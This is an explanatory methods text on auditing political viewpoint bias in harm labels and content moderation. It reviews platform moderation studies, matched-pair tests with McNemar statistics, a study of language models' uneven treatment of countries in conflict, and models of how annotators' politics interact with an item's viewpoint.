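Controlling for topic in the regression can hide a difference in how often each side's posts are labelled harmful. Suppose labellers are harsh on every post about immigration, and most of those posts are right-coded. A regression that controls for topic will then show little difference between the sides. This accurately describes how labellers treated posts within each topic, but under the harm rule, immigration probably isn't a more harmful subject than taxation. The auditor should report the results with and without the topic control, since a large difference between them suggests that labellers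 were reacting to the subject.

### When the severity codes are slanted

The comparison depends on the severity codes, and the coders who assign them have political views too. If the coders share the labellers' slant, the comparison will not detect it.

A small number of grading errors can hide the uneven labelling in case B. Suppose the coders wrongly grade 107 of the 800 mild right-coded items as severe, and labellers had marked 85 of those 107 as harmful. Labellers would then have marked 80% of the 307 right-coded items graded severe and 5% of the 693 graded mild. These rates are almost identical to those in case A, where the labelling was even. A slant in the coders' grading in the other direction would create an apparent gap where the labelling was even.

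The best protection is to have left-leaning and right-leaning coders grade every item separately. The auditor can then run the comparison once with each group's codes, and a result that appears under both is much more credible. It also helps to report how much miscoding would change the conclusion, so that readers can judge whether such errors are plausible. In this example, coders would have to misgrade about 13% of the mild right-coded items, mostly ones that labellers had marked.

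### Platform moderation and the YouTube comments

Most published work on the base-rate problem concerns social media, but it is relevant to safety training data for two reasons. A developer can train a filter on posts that moderators removed and posts they left up, which turns each decision into a harm label. Researchers who audit platforms also face the same problem as someone auditing labels, usually with worse data. They often can't see what a platform removed or why, whereas a label auditor can read the items labelled harmful because they are still in the training data.

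Most of these studies also classify content by the politics of its author or of the place where it appeared, so their results apply only loosely to a comparison of left-coded and right-coded content.

An early study of YouTube shows how much a raw gap in moderation rates can change. In *Bias Misperceived*, Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2019) collected 84,068 comments on 258 videos in January 2018 and looked for them again in June. About 3% had disappeared, and the researchers counted these as moderated. The rate was 4.20% under right-leaning videos, 79% higher than the 2.35% under left-leaning ones.

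But the comments under right-leaning videos also contained more swear words, a category that included racial slurs, and the videos themselves had more dislikes and were more often false. Jiang and colleagues therefore used each comment's other features to estimate how likely it was to belong to a right-leaning video, an estimate called a propensity score. When they compared comments with similar scores, which balances many features at once, the rates were 2.52% on the right and 2.51% on the left.

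That is a striking change, but some of the controls are debatable. The researchers controlled for dislikes because unpopular videos may attract more people who report comments. But if left-leaning users disliked and reported right-leaning videos because of their politics, controlling for dislikes would hide this. The researchers also controlled for how extreme a channel was, because extreme videos are more likely to call for violence or spread conspiracy theories. This choice matters because comments under videos from extreme channels were 51% more likely to disappear than those under videos from centrist channels. However, YouTube's rules covered violence and hate, and an opinion can be extreme without containing either.

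Jiang and colleagues could not tell whether YouTube, the person who posted the video or the commenter had removed a comment. They simulated what would happen if commenters had deleted up to half of the missing comments themselves, and still found no difference between left and right. The simulation assumed, however, that people on both sides delete their own comments equally often.

They also tested the problem of slanted severity codes. Their judgements of which videos were false came from Snopes and PolitiFact, two fact-checking organisations that some conservatives consider biased. They recalculated the results on the assumption that the fact-checkers had been too harsh on right-leaning videos. Assuming a slight bias made no difference. When they assumed a strong bias, for example that videos rated "half true" should have counted as true, comments under right-leaning videos did appear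 to be moderated unfairly. The same assumption about left-leaning videos produced the opposite result. Anyone who believes the fact-checkers are strongly biased therefore has no reason to accept the main finding.

### Twitter suspensions after the 2020 election

The best-known study of the problem appeared in *Nature* in 2024, and co-author Mosleh (2024) describes it in the press release *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*. The team identified 100,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020 and drew a random sample of 9,000, half of whom had used #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the first group and 4.5% of the second, so users of the Trump hashtag were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended.

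The researchers then examined the news links these users had shared in the month before the election. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 news sites, the 20 with the most traffic in each of three categories (mainstream, hyper-partisan and fake news). People who used the Trump hashtag shared far more links to low-rated sites.

Fact-checkers may lean left, so the researchers repeated the analysis with ratings from 970 ordinary Americans, balanced between Republicans and Democrats, according to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?* By these ratings, the median user of the Trump hashtag shared four times as many low-quality links as the median user of the Biden hashtag. The pattern also held when the researchers used only the Republicans' ratings. The balanced panel rated the New York Post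 and the Daily Mail relatively high, along with The New York Times, so it was not simply condemning conservative media. It gave its lowest scores to sites such as Before It's News.

The study also considered what politically neutral enforcement would do. *New Studies Shed Light on Misinformation, News Consumption, and Content Moderation* (Iyer, 2024) reproduces a chart caption stating that neutral policies "will lead to political asymmetries in suspension rates". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a platform ignores politics and every low-quality link carries a 5% chance of suspension. A user who shares four such links has a 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%, chance of suspension, compared with 5% for a user who shares one. These figures are close to the real suspension rates, but this is not evidence about Twitter, because the 5% was chosen for the example.

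The link between conservatism and low-quality news also appeared in seven other data sets from Twitter, Facebook and survey experiments, which covered 2016 to 2023 and included data from 16 countries. In the 16-country survey experiment, conservatives shared more clearly false claims about COVID-19 than liberals did. On Twitter, conservative politicians and other prominent figures in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom shared links to lower-quality sites than their liberal counterparts did.

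The study shows that a large gap in suspensions can arise without bias, but Mosleh says explicitly that the analyses don't rule out bias by Twitter. Cases A and B both have a gap, and even if one side has more severe items, the mild ones may still be treated unevenly. The closest equivalent to comparing within severity levels would be to compare suspension rates among users who had shared similar numbers of low-quality links. Even that would be inconclusive, because Twitter also suspended people for other reasons, such as threats or spam, and outsiders don't know why it suspended each account.

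Reason acknowledges the common complaint that "misinformation" is a vague category that can cover for bias, and considers the Republican-only ratings a good answer to it. They are a good answer on the quality of sites, but the panel did not rate individual stories, and a poor site can publish a true one. Renault and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the *Nature* study, list rating whole sites as a weakness of most earlier research, and add that posts with links are only a small fraction of what people share.

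The timing could also matter. Reason suggests that claims of a stolen election naturally came from Trump's supporters in 2020, and that Democrats were probably more likely to share dubious explanations of their own defeat in 2016. This can't explain the four-to-one difference in links, which the researchers measured before election day, but it might explain some of the suspensions, which happened over the following nine months.

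Renault and colleagues avoided some of these problems by studying Community Notes, where users judge individual posts. Their data can also be used to check whether hostile users were simply targeting one party. If people had attached weak notes to Republicans' posts for political reasons, a smaller share of those notes should have won agreement from users who usually disagree with each other. The share was larger, at 10.4% for notes on Republicans' posts and 6.8% for notes on Democrats' posts. An auditor could check harm labels in a similar way by giving a balanced panel a sample of the items marked harmful on each side. If the panel overturns many more of the labels on one side, labellers were probably too quick to mark that side's items as harmful.

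### Removals reported by users

Comparing only left and right would miss differences between other groups. In *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences for Conservative, Transgender, and Black Social Media Users*, Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021) asked 909 Americans whether a social media site had removed their content in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. Among conservatives, 34% said yes, compared with 25% of moderates and 30% of liberals. Among transgender respondents, 46% said yes, compared with 26% of cisgender respondents.

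In a regression that accounted for age, income, race and other factors, conservatives' odds of having had content removed were 1.8 times those of moderates, and transgender people's odds were 3.2 times those of everyone else. Black respondents did not differ significantly from white respondents in content removal, but they were more likely to have lost a whole account, as were conservatives and transgender people.

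The researchers then analysed detailed answers from 207 people in these three groups. Conservatives more often reported losing posts that were offensive, false or hateful, or that the platform had labelled that way. Transgender people reported losing posts that the site had treated as adult content even though the posts followed its rules, and Black people reported losing posts about racism. Haimson and colleagues concluded that removals of conservatives' posts often followed the rules, while many removals of transgender and Black people's posts were mistakes or fell into grey areas.

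This conclusion fits case A for conservatives and case B for the other two groups, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers could not see the posts, so they coded severity themselves from the users' descriptions. They disclose that they are all politically liberal and say they tried to consider the answers without regard to the respondents' politics, but a conservative team might still have put more of the conservatives' posts in the grey area. The question also excludes anyone who accepted that a removal was fair. Still, the survey is a good reason to record more than left and right when coding a sample. Posts about racism or transgender lives are often left-coded in the United States, and an average over all left-coded content could hide how labellers treated them.

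### Bias that pooling can hide or create

On Reddit, volunteers moderate each community, and their politics seem to affect what they remove. Huang, Choi and Wan (2024), in *Politically biased moderation drives echo chamber formation*, estimated the political leanings of 1.2 million users from their comments and connections. Godfrey (2024), who interviewed Huang about the study for *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*, reports that moderators in more than a hundred communities were more likely to remove comments that opposed their own politics. Huang says that Reddit leans left on average but the bias is "not limited to any one side".

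A comparison of left and right across the whole site could entirely miss moderators' political bias. Suppose left-leaning moderators remove 5% of left-wing comments and 10% of right-wing ones, and right-leaning moderators do the reverse. If their communities are equally large and each has as many left-wing comments as right-wing ones, the site removes 7.5% of each side's comments even though every moderator is biased. The same thing can happen in a data set whose annotators come from both sides, so the auditor should also compare rates for each annotator or labelling team if the records allow it.

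Another possible explanation for the Reddit result is that people who enter a hostile community to argue are ruder than the regulars, so moderators remove more of their comments even with a neutral rule. Separating rudeness from viewpoint requires the same severity coding as before.

Pooling can create a gap as well as hide one. Ibrahim and Girmay tested the common accusation that TikTok quietly hides one side's posts. They measured reach, meaning how many views a video gets relative to its account's followers. They followed 67 accounts for most of April 2026 and recorded each video's views every hour, which produced 556,946 observations. When they pooled these, videos on the two sides of the Israel–Palestine conflict differed in reach with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴⁶, which seemed to rule out chance.

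Hourly counts for the same video are nearly identical, and videos from the same account also resemble each other. When the researchers used one figure per account, they found no significant difference (p = 0.81). They then assigned the accounts to sides at random, so that no real effect could exist. The test that pooled hourly counts was still significant 95% of the time, compared with about 4% for the test that used one figure per account.

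The two sides also differed in ways unrelated to any hidden penalty. The median pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the median pro-Israeli one, and mostly posted in Arabic. The study had too few accounts to detect small differences, so it rules out only moderate or large ones. Ibrahim and Girmay recommend reporting this limit and the number of independent observations.

Harm labels have the same problem whenever a data set contains families of similar items. A model may have written 20 prompts from one example, or one annotator may have labelled hundreds of posts. The standard correction divides the number of items by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each family and ρ measures how alike the labels within a family are, from 0 to 1. If the 800 mild items on each side in case B came in families of 20 with ρ = 0.3, the divisor would be 6.7, and each side's items would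 count as only about 119 independent ones. The margin of error on the 10-point gap would grow from 2.9 points to about 7.5. The true gap could then be well below the five-point threshold, and the auditor would need more families, because more items from the same ones would add little.

### What the data leave out

Rates can change quickly, so the period the data cover matters. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) compared Facebook posts that disappeared around the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 with posts that stayed up. In the ordinary period before the attack, the missing and remaining posts had a similar political balance, measured by engagement. Around 6 January, removals fell disproportionately on right-leaning pages. Facebook may have become stricter with the right, or those pages may have posted more that broke its rules, and the balance of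 removals cannot distinguish these explanations. A filter trained on decisions from those weeks would show a much larger gap between left and right than one trained on decisions from the months before.

Moderation can also affect what people write. In *Spiral of Silence*, Bao and Liu (2025) built a mathematical model in which moderators remove only toxic posts and ignore politics, yet people with minority views may still write fewer non-toxic posts. The result is theoretical, but if it holds in practice, data from a moderated site will contain too few mild items from whichever side is outnumbered there. The overall rate for that side would then look worse than it should, and the auditor would have fewer mild items to compare.

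Records of removals also leave out the harmful posts that a system missed. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) tested AutoMod, the automatic moderation tool of the streaming site Twitch, by using bots to send it messages. Even at its strictest setting, AutoMod flagged only 22% of the hateful content. A system that misses so much could easily miss more from one side than from the other, and an auditor couldn't detect this by studying only what it caught. The Twitch researchers could measure the misses because they had chosen the messages. An auditor who writes the test items can also arrange them in matched pairs.

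## Testing labels with matched pairs

Comparing the existing labels in a data set works only if coders grade severity fairly. Matched pairs remove the need for grading, as long as the two versions in each pair are equally severe. Most of the work in a matched-pair test is making sure they are.

Researchers used this method early on to test toxicity classifiers, programs that score how rude or hateful a comment is. Dixon and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, filled the same sentence templates with different identity terms. Their classifier, trained on Wikipedia comments, gave high scores to harmless sentences containing words such as "gay", because those words were unusually common in the toxic training comments. Garg and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, asked more generally how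 a prediction would change if the same sentence referred to a different group. A classifier that treats "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as harmless fails their test. An auditor can run the same test with parties, causes and countries, on human labellers as well as software.

### Three kinds of change

| Change | One version | Other version | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
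| Swap the target | "Labour voters are parasites" | "Conservative voters are parasites" | The insult |
| Swap the actor | "Write a statement defending the climate protesters who blocked the motorway" | "Write a statement defending the anti-immigration protesters who blocked the motorway" | The act and the request |
| Reverse the stance | "Write a speech arguing that we should admit more refugees" | "Write a speech arguing that we should admit fewer refugees" | The topic, the group and the format |

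Swapping the target works well for insults and threats, and it is the easiest change to make without altering anything else. But it shows only whether labellers protect some targets more than others. They could treat insults to both parties alike and still mark one side's arguments about immigration as harmful.

Swapping the actor shows whether labellers judge an act by who did it, and survey evidence suggests they might. In *People are more likely to describe a violent event as terrorism*, Huff and Kertzer (2017) report that Americans were more likely to call a violent incident terrorism if the perpetrator was Muslim, and also if the motive was policy change rather than a personal dispute. An auditor should therefore state the same motive in both versions. If the text leaves it out, readers may infer it from the actor's identity, and the two versions will then differ in motive as well.

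Reversing the stance comes closest to testing viewpoint, but it also changes the most. The two positions should be equally strong. "Admit no refugees" should be paired with "admit every refugee", because pairing it with "admit more refugees" would compare an extreme position with a moderate one. Anthropic and others test finished chatbots with opposed requests of this kind.

Some published pairs are less closely matched than any of these. For example, *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* pairs Obama with Reagan. The two presidents have very different records, so unequal treatment of them is harder to interpret.

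### Sending the pairs through the original process

Few items in a training set already have a matched counterpart, so the auditor usually has to write one and get it labeled. The results apply to the original data only if the new labels come from the same process, with the same written rule, annotator pool and voting rule. If the original annotators saw AI labels, the new ones should see labels from the same AI model. If the original annotators have left, the auditor can recruit replacements from the same source and have them label a few hundred of the original items. The replacements are a reasonable substitute if they agree with the old labels about as often as the original annotators agreed with each other.

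Preference data need an extra step because annotators compare two responses. The auditor writes one refusal and one helpful answer, then adapts both to each version of the request, changing as little as possible. The auditor then counts how often annotators prefer the refusal for only one version. Having a chatbot write each helpful answer separately would be quicker, but if it wrote a worse answer for one side, annotators could have a good reason to prefer the refusal there.

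The pairs should include plenty of borderline items. Labellers will mark an explicit death threat as harmful and a polite question about tax as harmless whichever party appears in it, so pairs like these rarely reveal asymmetry. But a set made up mostly of borderline items will show a larger gap between parties than the data set as a whole, so the auditor should report how common such items are in the real data.

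Annotators who see both versions of an item tend to make their labels match. Someone who has just marked "Labour voters are parasites" as hateful will probably mark the Conservative version too, if only to be consistent. If the true gap is 6 points but a third of annotators recognise the second version and repeat their earlier label, the measured gap falls to 4 points, below the five-point threshold.

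Splitting the annotators into two groups at random keeps anyone from seeing both versions of a pair. One group labels the left-coded version of the odd-numbered pairs and the right-coded version of the even-numbered ones, and the other group labels the rest. Each annotator therefore labels items from both sides, so an unusually strict annotator is strict with both. This design adds noise, because different people label the two versions and people often disagree even about the same item. Scattering the test items thinly among ordinary ones also helps, because an annotator who sees ten sentences about parasites in a row will guess the purpose.

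### When a swap changes more than the viewpoint

A swap can turn a true statement into a false one. "Donald Trump was convicted of a felony" is true, but the same sentence about Joe Biden is false, so a rule that covers false claims could correctly label them differently. This happens often with named politicians and can mostly be avoided by using unnamed ones, such as "a Republican senator" and "a Democratic senator".

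The groups named in a pair of posts may also differ in legal status. The United States and the European Union list Hamas, but not the Israeli army, as a terrorist organisation. If the harm rule forbids praise for listed terrorist organisations, a post praising Hamas and a post praising the Israeli army are not a matched pair, even if every other word is the same.

Some phrases change meaning when the group is swapped, because their meaning depends on that group's history. "Go back to picking cotton" evokes slavery when said to a Black American but is just odd when said to a white one. Garg and colleagues called such cases asymmetric counterfactuals and recognised that a classifier should not always score both versions alike.

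A difference in plausibility between the two versions is harder to spot. A report that animal-rights activists broke into a laboratory sounds ordinary, but the same report about anti-tax activists sounds invented. A labeller may mark the second as misinformation without being hostile to people who oppose taxes. Choosing an act that either group might commit, such as blocking a road, reduces the problem.

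A panel with equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning people is a better judge of whether the two versions of a pair match than the auditor, who wrote them. The panel members don't label any items. Before labelling begins, they read both versions and say whether they differ in severity, truth, legal status or plausibility. If most of the left-leaning members or most of the right-leaning members see a difference that matters under the rule, the auditor rewrites the pair or reports it separately. The auditor shouldn't simply drop disputed pairs, because the panel will probably dispute immigration and gender more than road tax, and the remaining pairs could then come mostly from topics on which nobody expected bias. The auditor should report how many pairs each topic lost.

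Matched pairs also need controls, because labels can change for no political reason. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026), which tests language models that label reports of violence in West Africa, compares each meaningful edit with a neutral one. In one report, the army repels the jihadist group Boko Haram. The test edit replaces "military" with "security forces", and the neutral edit just adds "afterwards". If both edits change the label equally often, the labeller is unstable, and the changes may have nothing to do with the choice of actor.

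Neutral edits also need checking. Another edit in the same study adds "in self-defense" to a report that soldiers shot at protesters, while the control says they "reported" shooting. "Reported" turns a plain fact into the army's account, which might reasonably affect a label. As a different kind of control, an auditor could swap two fictional parties in the same sentences and see how often the labels change when no real loyalties are involved.

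Rozado's 19 templates produced thousands of sentences with little effort, but people seldom write "[group] are [adjective]" with nothing around it. Labellers may react to such a sentence differently than they would to a real post, where the surrounding text shows whether the writer is joking, quoting or threatening someone. Rewriting real items from the data set gives more natural pairs, but it takes more work and creates more chances to change something by accident.

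Half of the originals should be left-coded and half right-coded, because rewrites are often clumsier than originals and clumsiness may affect labels. Suppose labellers mark rewrites as harmful 3 percentage points more often than originals, regardless of the text's political slant. If every original is left-coded, the audit will wrongly show a 3-point gap against the right. An even split cancels out this effect, and the auditor can measure it by comparing the two halves.

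### Counting the pairs

Suppose labellers have judged 400 pairs, each with a left-coded and a right-coded version:

| | Left-coded version marked harmful | Left-coded version not marked |
|---|---|---|
| Right-coded version marked harmful | 120 | 35 |
| Right-coded version not marked | 15 | 230 |

They marked 155 right-coded versions (38.75%) and 135 left-coded ones (33.75%), a gap of 5 points. The whole gap comes from the 50 discordant pairs. In each of the other 350 pairs, both versions received the same label, so those pairs add equally to both rates.

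If viewpoint made no difference, each discordant pair would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. About 25 of the 50 should then count against each side. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from an even one. With b pairs marked only in the right-coded version and c only in the left-coded one, the statistic is:

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (35 − 15)² / 50 = 8

Chance alone would produce a value of 8 or more about once in 200 audits (p ≈ 0.005). The exact coin-toss calculation, which is safer when there are few discordant pairs, gives p ≈ 0.007. The result meets both conditions of the standard adopted earlier, since the gap reaches five points and chance is an unlikely explanation.

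The p-value says little about the size of the gap. If the same 50 discordant pairs had come from 4,000 pairs instead of 400, the statistic would still be 8, but the gap would be half a point. The auditor should also report a margin of error. The standard error of the gap, where n is the number of pairs, is:

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(50 − 1) / 400 = 1.75 points

The 95% interval runs from about 1.6 to 8.4 points. This is good evidence of some gap in this example, but the true gap could be well below five points.

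Ignoring the pairing would lose most of the test's power. Comparing 38.75% with 33.75% as if the versions were two unrelated samples of 400 gives p ≈ 0.14, and the auditor would probably report no clear difference. Pairing helps because most of the variation in labels comes from the items' content, which is the same in both versions.

The number of pairs needed depends on how many are discordant. If one pair in eight is discordant, as here, an auditor needs about 390 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap. Noisier labelling produces more discordant pairs in both directions, so it requires a larger sample.

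### Gaps that depend on the topic

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but labellers often favour the same side across pairs on the same topic. Suppose the 400 pairs cover 20 topics, with 20 pairs each, and that labellers marked only the right-coded version as harmful in nine immigration pairs and eight gender pairs. On neither topic did they ever mark only the left-coded version. These two topics then account for 17 pairs of the overall gap of 20. On the other 18 topics combined, the split was 18 to 15, a gap of less than one percentage point.

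To allow for this, the auditor can subtract the number of pairs against the left from the number against the right in each topic, then test whether the mean of the 20 results differs from zero. If seven of the other 18 topics score +1, four score −1 and seven score 0, the p-value rises from 0.005 to about 0.11. The average gap is still 5 points, but the interval now runs from about −1 to 11.

The evidence is too thin to support a claim about political topics in general, but that does not mean the labels are fair, and the results for immigration and gender look very uneven. The auditor noticed those two topics only after seeing the labels, and with 20 topics and a 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look biased by luck alone. The right response is therefore to write new pairs on immigration and gender and test again.

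Gaps in opposite directions can cancel, as in the Reddit example. Suppose 200 pairs concern immigration, and labellers mark only the right-coded version as harmful in 30 and only the left-coded version in 5. On another 200 pairs about policing, the numbers are reversed. Each side then totals 35, so the overall gap and McNemar's statistic are both zero, even though each topic has a gap of 12.5 points and a statistic of nearly 18.

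*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested whether eleven language models recommended a stronger response when a description suggested that the person involved was Muslim. When that person left a bag near a subway, nine models escalated the response in English and eight did in Mandarin Chinese. When the person loitered at a monument, a few models sharply lowered their response and most of the others barely changed it. Averaging these shifts would let increases and decreases offset each other, making the models look more even-handed than they were. The study also averages the sizes of the shifts regardless of direction, which avoids this problem.

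For harm labels, the equivalent is the total share of discordant pairs. In the immigration and policing example, it is 70 out of 400, or 17.5%. If a neutral edit to the same items changes only 8% of labels, viewpoint is affecting many labels even though the overall gap is zero. The auditor should report this share and the gap for each topic chosen in advance.

### Countries in conflict and invented countries

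The most thorough recent use of controls is in *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven language models with public weights on invented breaches of international law. One scenario, set in 2028, has two versions. In the first, Russian forces bomb an apartment building in "Eastville" to kill a single suspected militant, and 106 Ukrainian civilians die. The second version is identical except that Ukrainian forces drop the bomb and the dead civilians are Russian.

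The researchers used 61 scenarios and 32 pairs of countries. Half of the pairs had fought since 2020 or were in a military dispute, such as China and the United States. The rest were controls, either real countries with no recent conflict, such as France and Germany, or invented ones, such as Valdoria and Kestran. Each prompt asked the model to classify the act under the law, rate its severity, defend the attacker or argue for the victim.

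Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, compared the two responses to each of the 5,600 pairs of prompts. It scored how unevenly they treated the countries in wording, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and blame, for a total score from 0 to 15. The responses are analyses written by chatbots rather than harm labels, but the same design would also work for labels.

| Model | Countries in conflict or dispute | Control countries | Difference (95% interval) | Conflict score without rejected premises |
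|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.95 | 2.45 | 0.50 (0.30 to 0.69) | 2.95 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.87 | 2.23 | 0.64 (0.22 to 1.07) | 2.83 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.53 | 3.75 | 0.78 (0.45 to 1.12) | 4.52 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 3.78 | 2.90 | 0.88 (0.67 to 1.07) | 3.75 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 4.95 | 3.63 | 1.32 (0.88 to 1.74) | 4.87 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.16 | 2.43 | 1.73 (1.33 to 2.14) | 3.11 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 4.96 | 2.85 | 2.11 (1.53 to 2.68) | 3.27 |

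Every model treated countries in conflict or dispute less evenly than control countries. Without the controls, the first column of scores would be misleading. GPT-OSS-20B looks worse than Qwen3.5-397B in that column, but most of GPT-OSS-20B's inconsistency also appears with control countries.

Abboud and colleagues also measured how much two responses differ when the countries stay the same and only the prompt's opening line is reworded. On the conflict items, the average score was 2.54, compared with 3.78 when they swapped the countries. So about two thirds of the apparent bias was ordinary variation between two long answers. Auditors of harm labels can get a similar baseline by having some items labeled twice.

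Plausibility explains part of the remaining asymmetry. In 22.3% of the conflict pairs, Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise for only one of the two countries, for example by objecting that the events had not happened. When the researchers told the models to accept the stated facts, Qwen3.5-122B's score fell by 1.08 points. When they moved the scenarios from 2028 to 2023, a year the training data covered, Qwen3.5-397B's score rose by 1.19. The treatment is unequal either way, because someone who asks about one country gets an analysis that someone who asks about the other does not. But a model that disputes hypothetical facts needs a different remedy from one that favours a country.

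Disputed statehood had less effect. Without Israel–Palestine, China–Taiwan and Serbia–Kosovo, the differences between conflict and control countries still ranged from 0.51 to 1.85 points, and all seven intervals stayed above zero.

The intervals in the table account for similarity among prompts built from the same scenario. Prompts about the same two countries also resemble each other. When the researchers accounted for that similarity instead, the interval for Qwen3.5-122B widened to 1.14–3.08, which still excludes zero. Both Qwen models, developed by the Chinese company Alibaba, were especially uneven on scenarios involving China.

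The direction of the bias is less certain than its size. Across all seven models, responses favoured Ukraine over Russia in 176 pairs and Russia over Ukraine in 28. China–Taiwan had the highest average unevenness of any country pair, at 5.33, but responses favoured China in 106 pairs and Taiwan in 96, so a measure of direction alone would have made China–Taiwan look nearly balanced.

The judge's own knowledge also affected its verdicts on which side the responses favoured. It found that they favoured South Korea over North Korea in 84% of the sampled pairs that leaned either way when the names were visible, but in only 65% when the names were hidden. The judge may have been biased, or it may have legitimately used facts that the masking removed. Hiding the names lowered the unevenness scores for conflict pairs by only 0.25 points on average, which makes those scores more trustworthy than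 the verdicts. Even with invented countries, responses favoured Aurelia over Ferrum in 76% of the pairs with a clear direction, perhaps because of how the names sound.

The severity ratings are the study's closest equivalent to harm labels, and they need no judge. On a scale from 1 to 10, the two versions differed by an average of 0.37 points for countries in conflict or dispute and 0.22 for the controls. Those gaps are small, but nearly everything in the scenarios was an atrocity and the median rating was 10, so the models had little room to rate one country's version higher than the other's. Milder scenarios, such as a disputed border search or a brief naval blockade, would have left more room for a difference.

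## Testing whether labels depend on who the annotators are

A matched-pair test changes an item's viewpoint and keeps the labelling process the same. An auditor can also keep the items the same and change the annotators. If left-leaning and right-leaning people label the same items differently, the labels in a data set depend partly on which annotators the developer hired.

### Separating items, annotators and their interaction

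The auditor recruits people of known politics, about equally many from each side, and has them label the same left-coded and right-coded items under the original harm rule. Suppose the annotators are American liberals and conservatives. Here are two results the auditor might get:

| | Left-coded items marked harmful | Right-coded items marked harmful | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, liberals | 40% | 40% | 40% |
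| Case 1, conservatives | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Case 2, liberals | 20% | 50% | 35% |
| Case 2, conservatives | 50% | 20% | 35% |

In case 1, liberal annotators are stricter on average, but equally strict with both sides' content. Hiring more of them would produce more harm labels without favouring the left or the right. In case 2, both groups have the same average, but each marks the other side's content as harmful far more often than its own. Comparing averages would miss this bias, and hiring more liberals would shift harm labels onto right-coded items.

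Viewpoint asymmetry therefore shows up in the interaction between the annotator's politics and the item's viewpoint, not in the average difference between the groups. To calculate the interaction, the auditor finds each group's gap between right-coded and left-coded items and subtracts one gap from the other. The result is 0 in case 1 and (50 − 20) − (20 − 50) = 60 points in case 2. The gap in the labels would move by this amount if the developer replaced an all-conservative pool with an all-liberal one.

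Real items vary in severity and real annotators vary in strictness, so researchers usually estimate the interaction with a mixed-effects model:

rating = a + b·Right + c·Conservative + d·(Right × Conservative) + item + annotator + error

"Right" is ½ for right-coded items and −½ for left-coded ones, and "Conservative" works the same way for annotators. The "item" term measures how harmful people in general find that item, and the "annotator" term measures how strict that person is. The coefficient c is the average difference between the groups, which is −10 points in case 1 and 0 in case 2. The interaction d is 0 in case 1 and −60 in case 2, where it is negative because conservatives are the group that marks fewer right-coded items as harmful. For yes-or-no labels, the same formula can predict the log odds of a harm label.

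Without the annotator term, the model would treat 200 labels from one strict conservative as 200 separate pieces of evidence about conservatives, much like the pooled hourly counts in the TikTok study. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) shows how much this can matter. It reanalysed 262 people's ratings of how offensive Reddit comments were. After allowing for each annotator's own strictness, it found that no recorded characteristic, including politics, had a clear effect by itself, although earlier researchers had reported such effects. Two interactions remained, one of which was that hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'. The method shrinks small and uncertain effects towards zero, so it could have missed modest ones.

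A simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer when everyone labels the same number of items. For each annotator, the auditor subtracts the share of left-coded items marked harmful from the share for right-coded items, then compares the two groups' average gaps. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, the auditor needs about 90 annotators from each side for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between those averages.

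An interaction can have causes other than viewpoint. If conservatives dislike swearing more than liberals do, and the left-coded items contain more swearing, the model will show an interaction even if nobody cares about the politics. To prevent this, auditors can use matched pairs as the items and show each annotator only one version of each pair. The pairs also reveal a slant that both groups share. If liberals and conservatives both mark right-coded versions as harmful 10 percentage points more often, the interaction is zero, but the labels are still uneven.

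Averages can hide differences between groups of annotators. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) analysed hate-speech ratings of comments about people of colour. White annotators gave only slightly higher scores on average than annotators of colour, but different kinds of content predicted a high score in each group. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), conservatives tended to tag fewer posts about US elections as speculation but more as hate speech. If an auditor combined these two labels into a single "harmful" category, the differences could cancel out.

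### Racist posts, dialect and swearing

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) is the founding study of how annotators' beliefs affect these judgements. Americans rated how offensive and how racist they found three types of social media post: anti-Black posts, posts in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans), and posts containing swear words that did not refer to any group.

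The study had two rounds, because having many people rate many posts is expensive. In the first, 641 people rated the same 15 posts, five of each type. About 59% of these annotators were liberal and 29% conservative. In the second, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six annotators per post: two white liberals, two white conservatives and two Black people.

The annotators also answered questions about seven attitudes: support for the freedom to say offensive things, belief that hate speech does harm, racist beliefs, traditionalism, insistence on correct English, empathy, and altruism.

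The table shows how ratings varied with the annotator's politics. A positive number means that conservatives gave higher ratings. The figures for the 15 posts are correlations and those for the 571 posts are regression coefficients, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

| Type of post | Offensive, 15 posts | Racist, 15 posts | Offensive, 571 posts | Racist, 571 posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
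| Anti-Black | −0.37 | −0.44 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| African American English | No clear effect | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Swearing | 0.17 | No clear effect | 0.13 (borderline) | 0.20 |

Sap and colleagues found that conservatives rated anti-Black posts as less offensive than liberals did, but swearing as more offensive. An interaction between annotators' politics and the type of post would produce opposite effects like these. However, the researchers analysed each type of post separately and did not test whether the effects differed.

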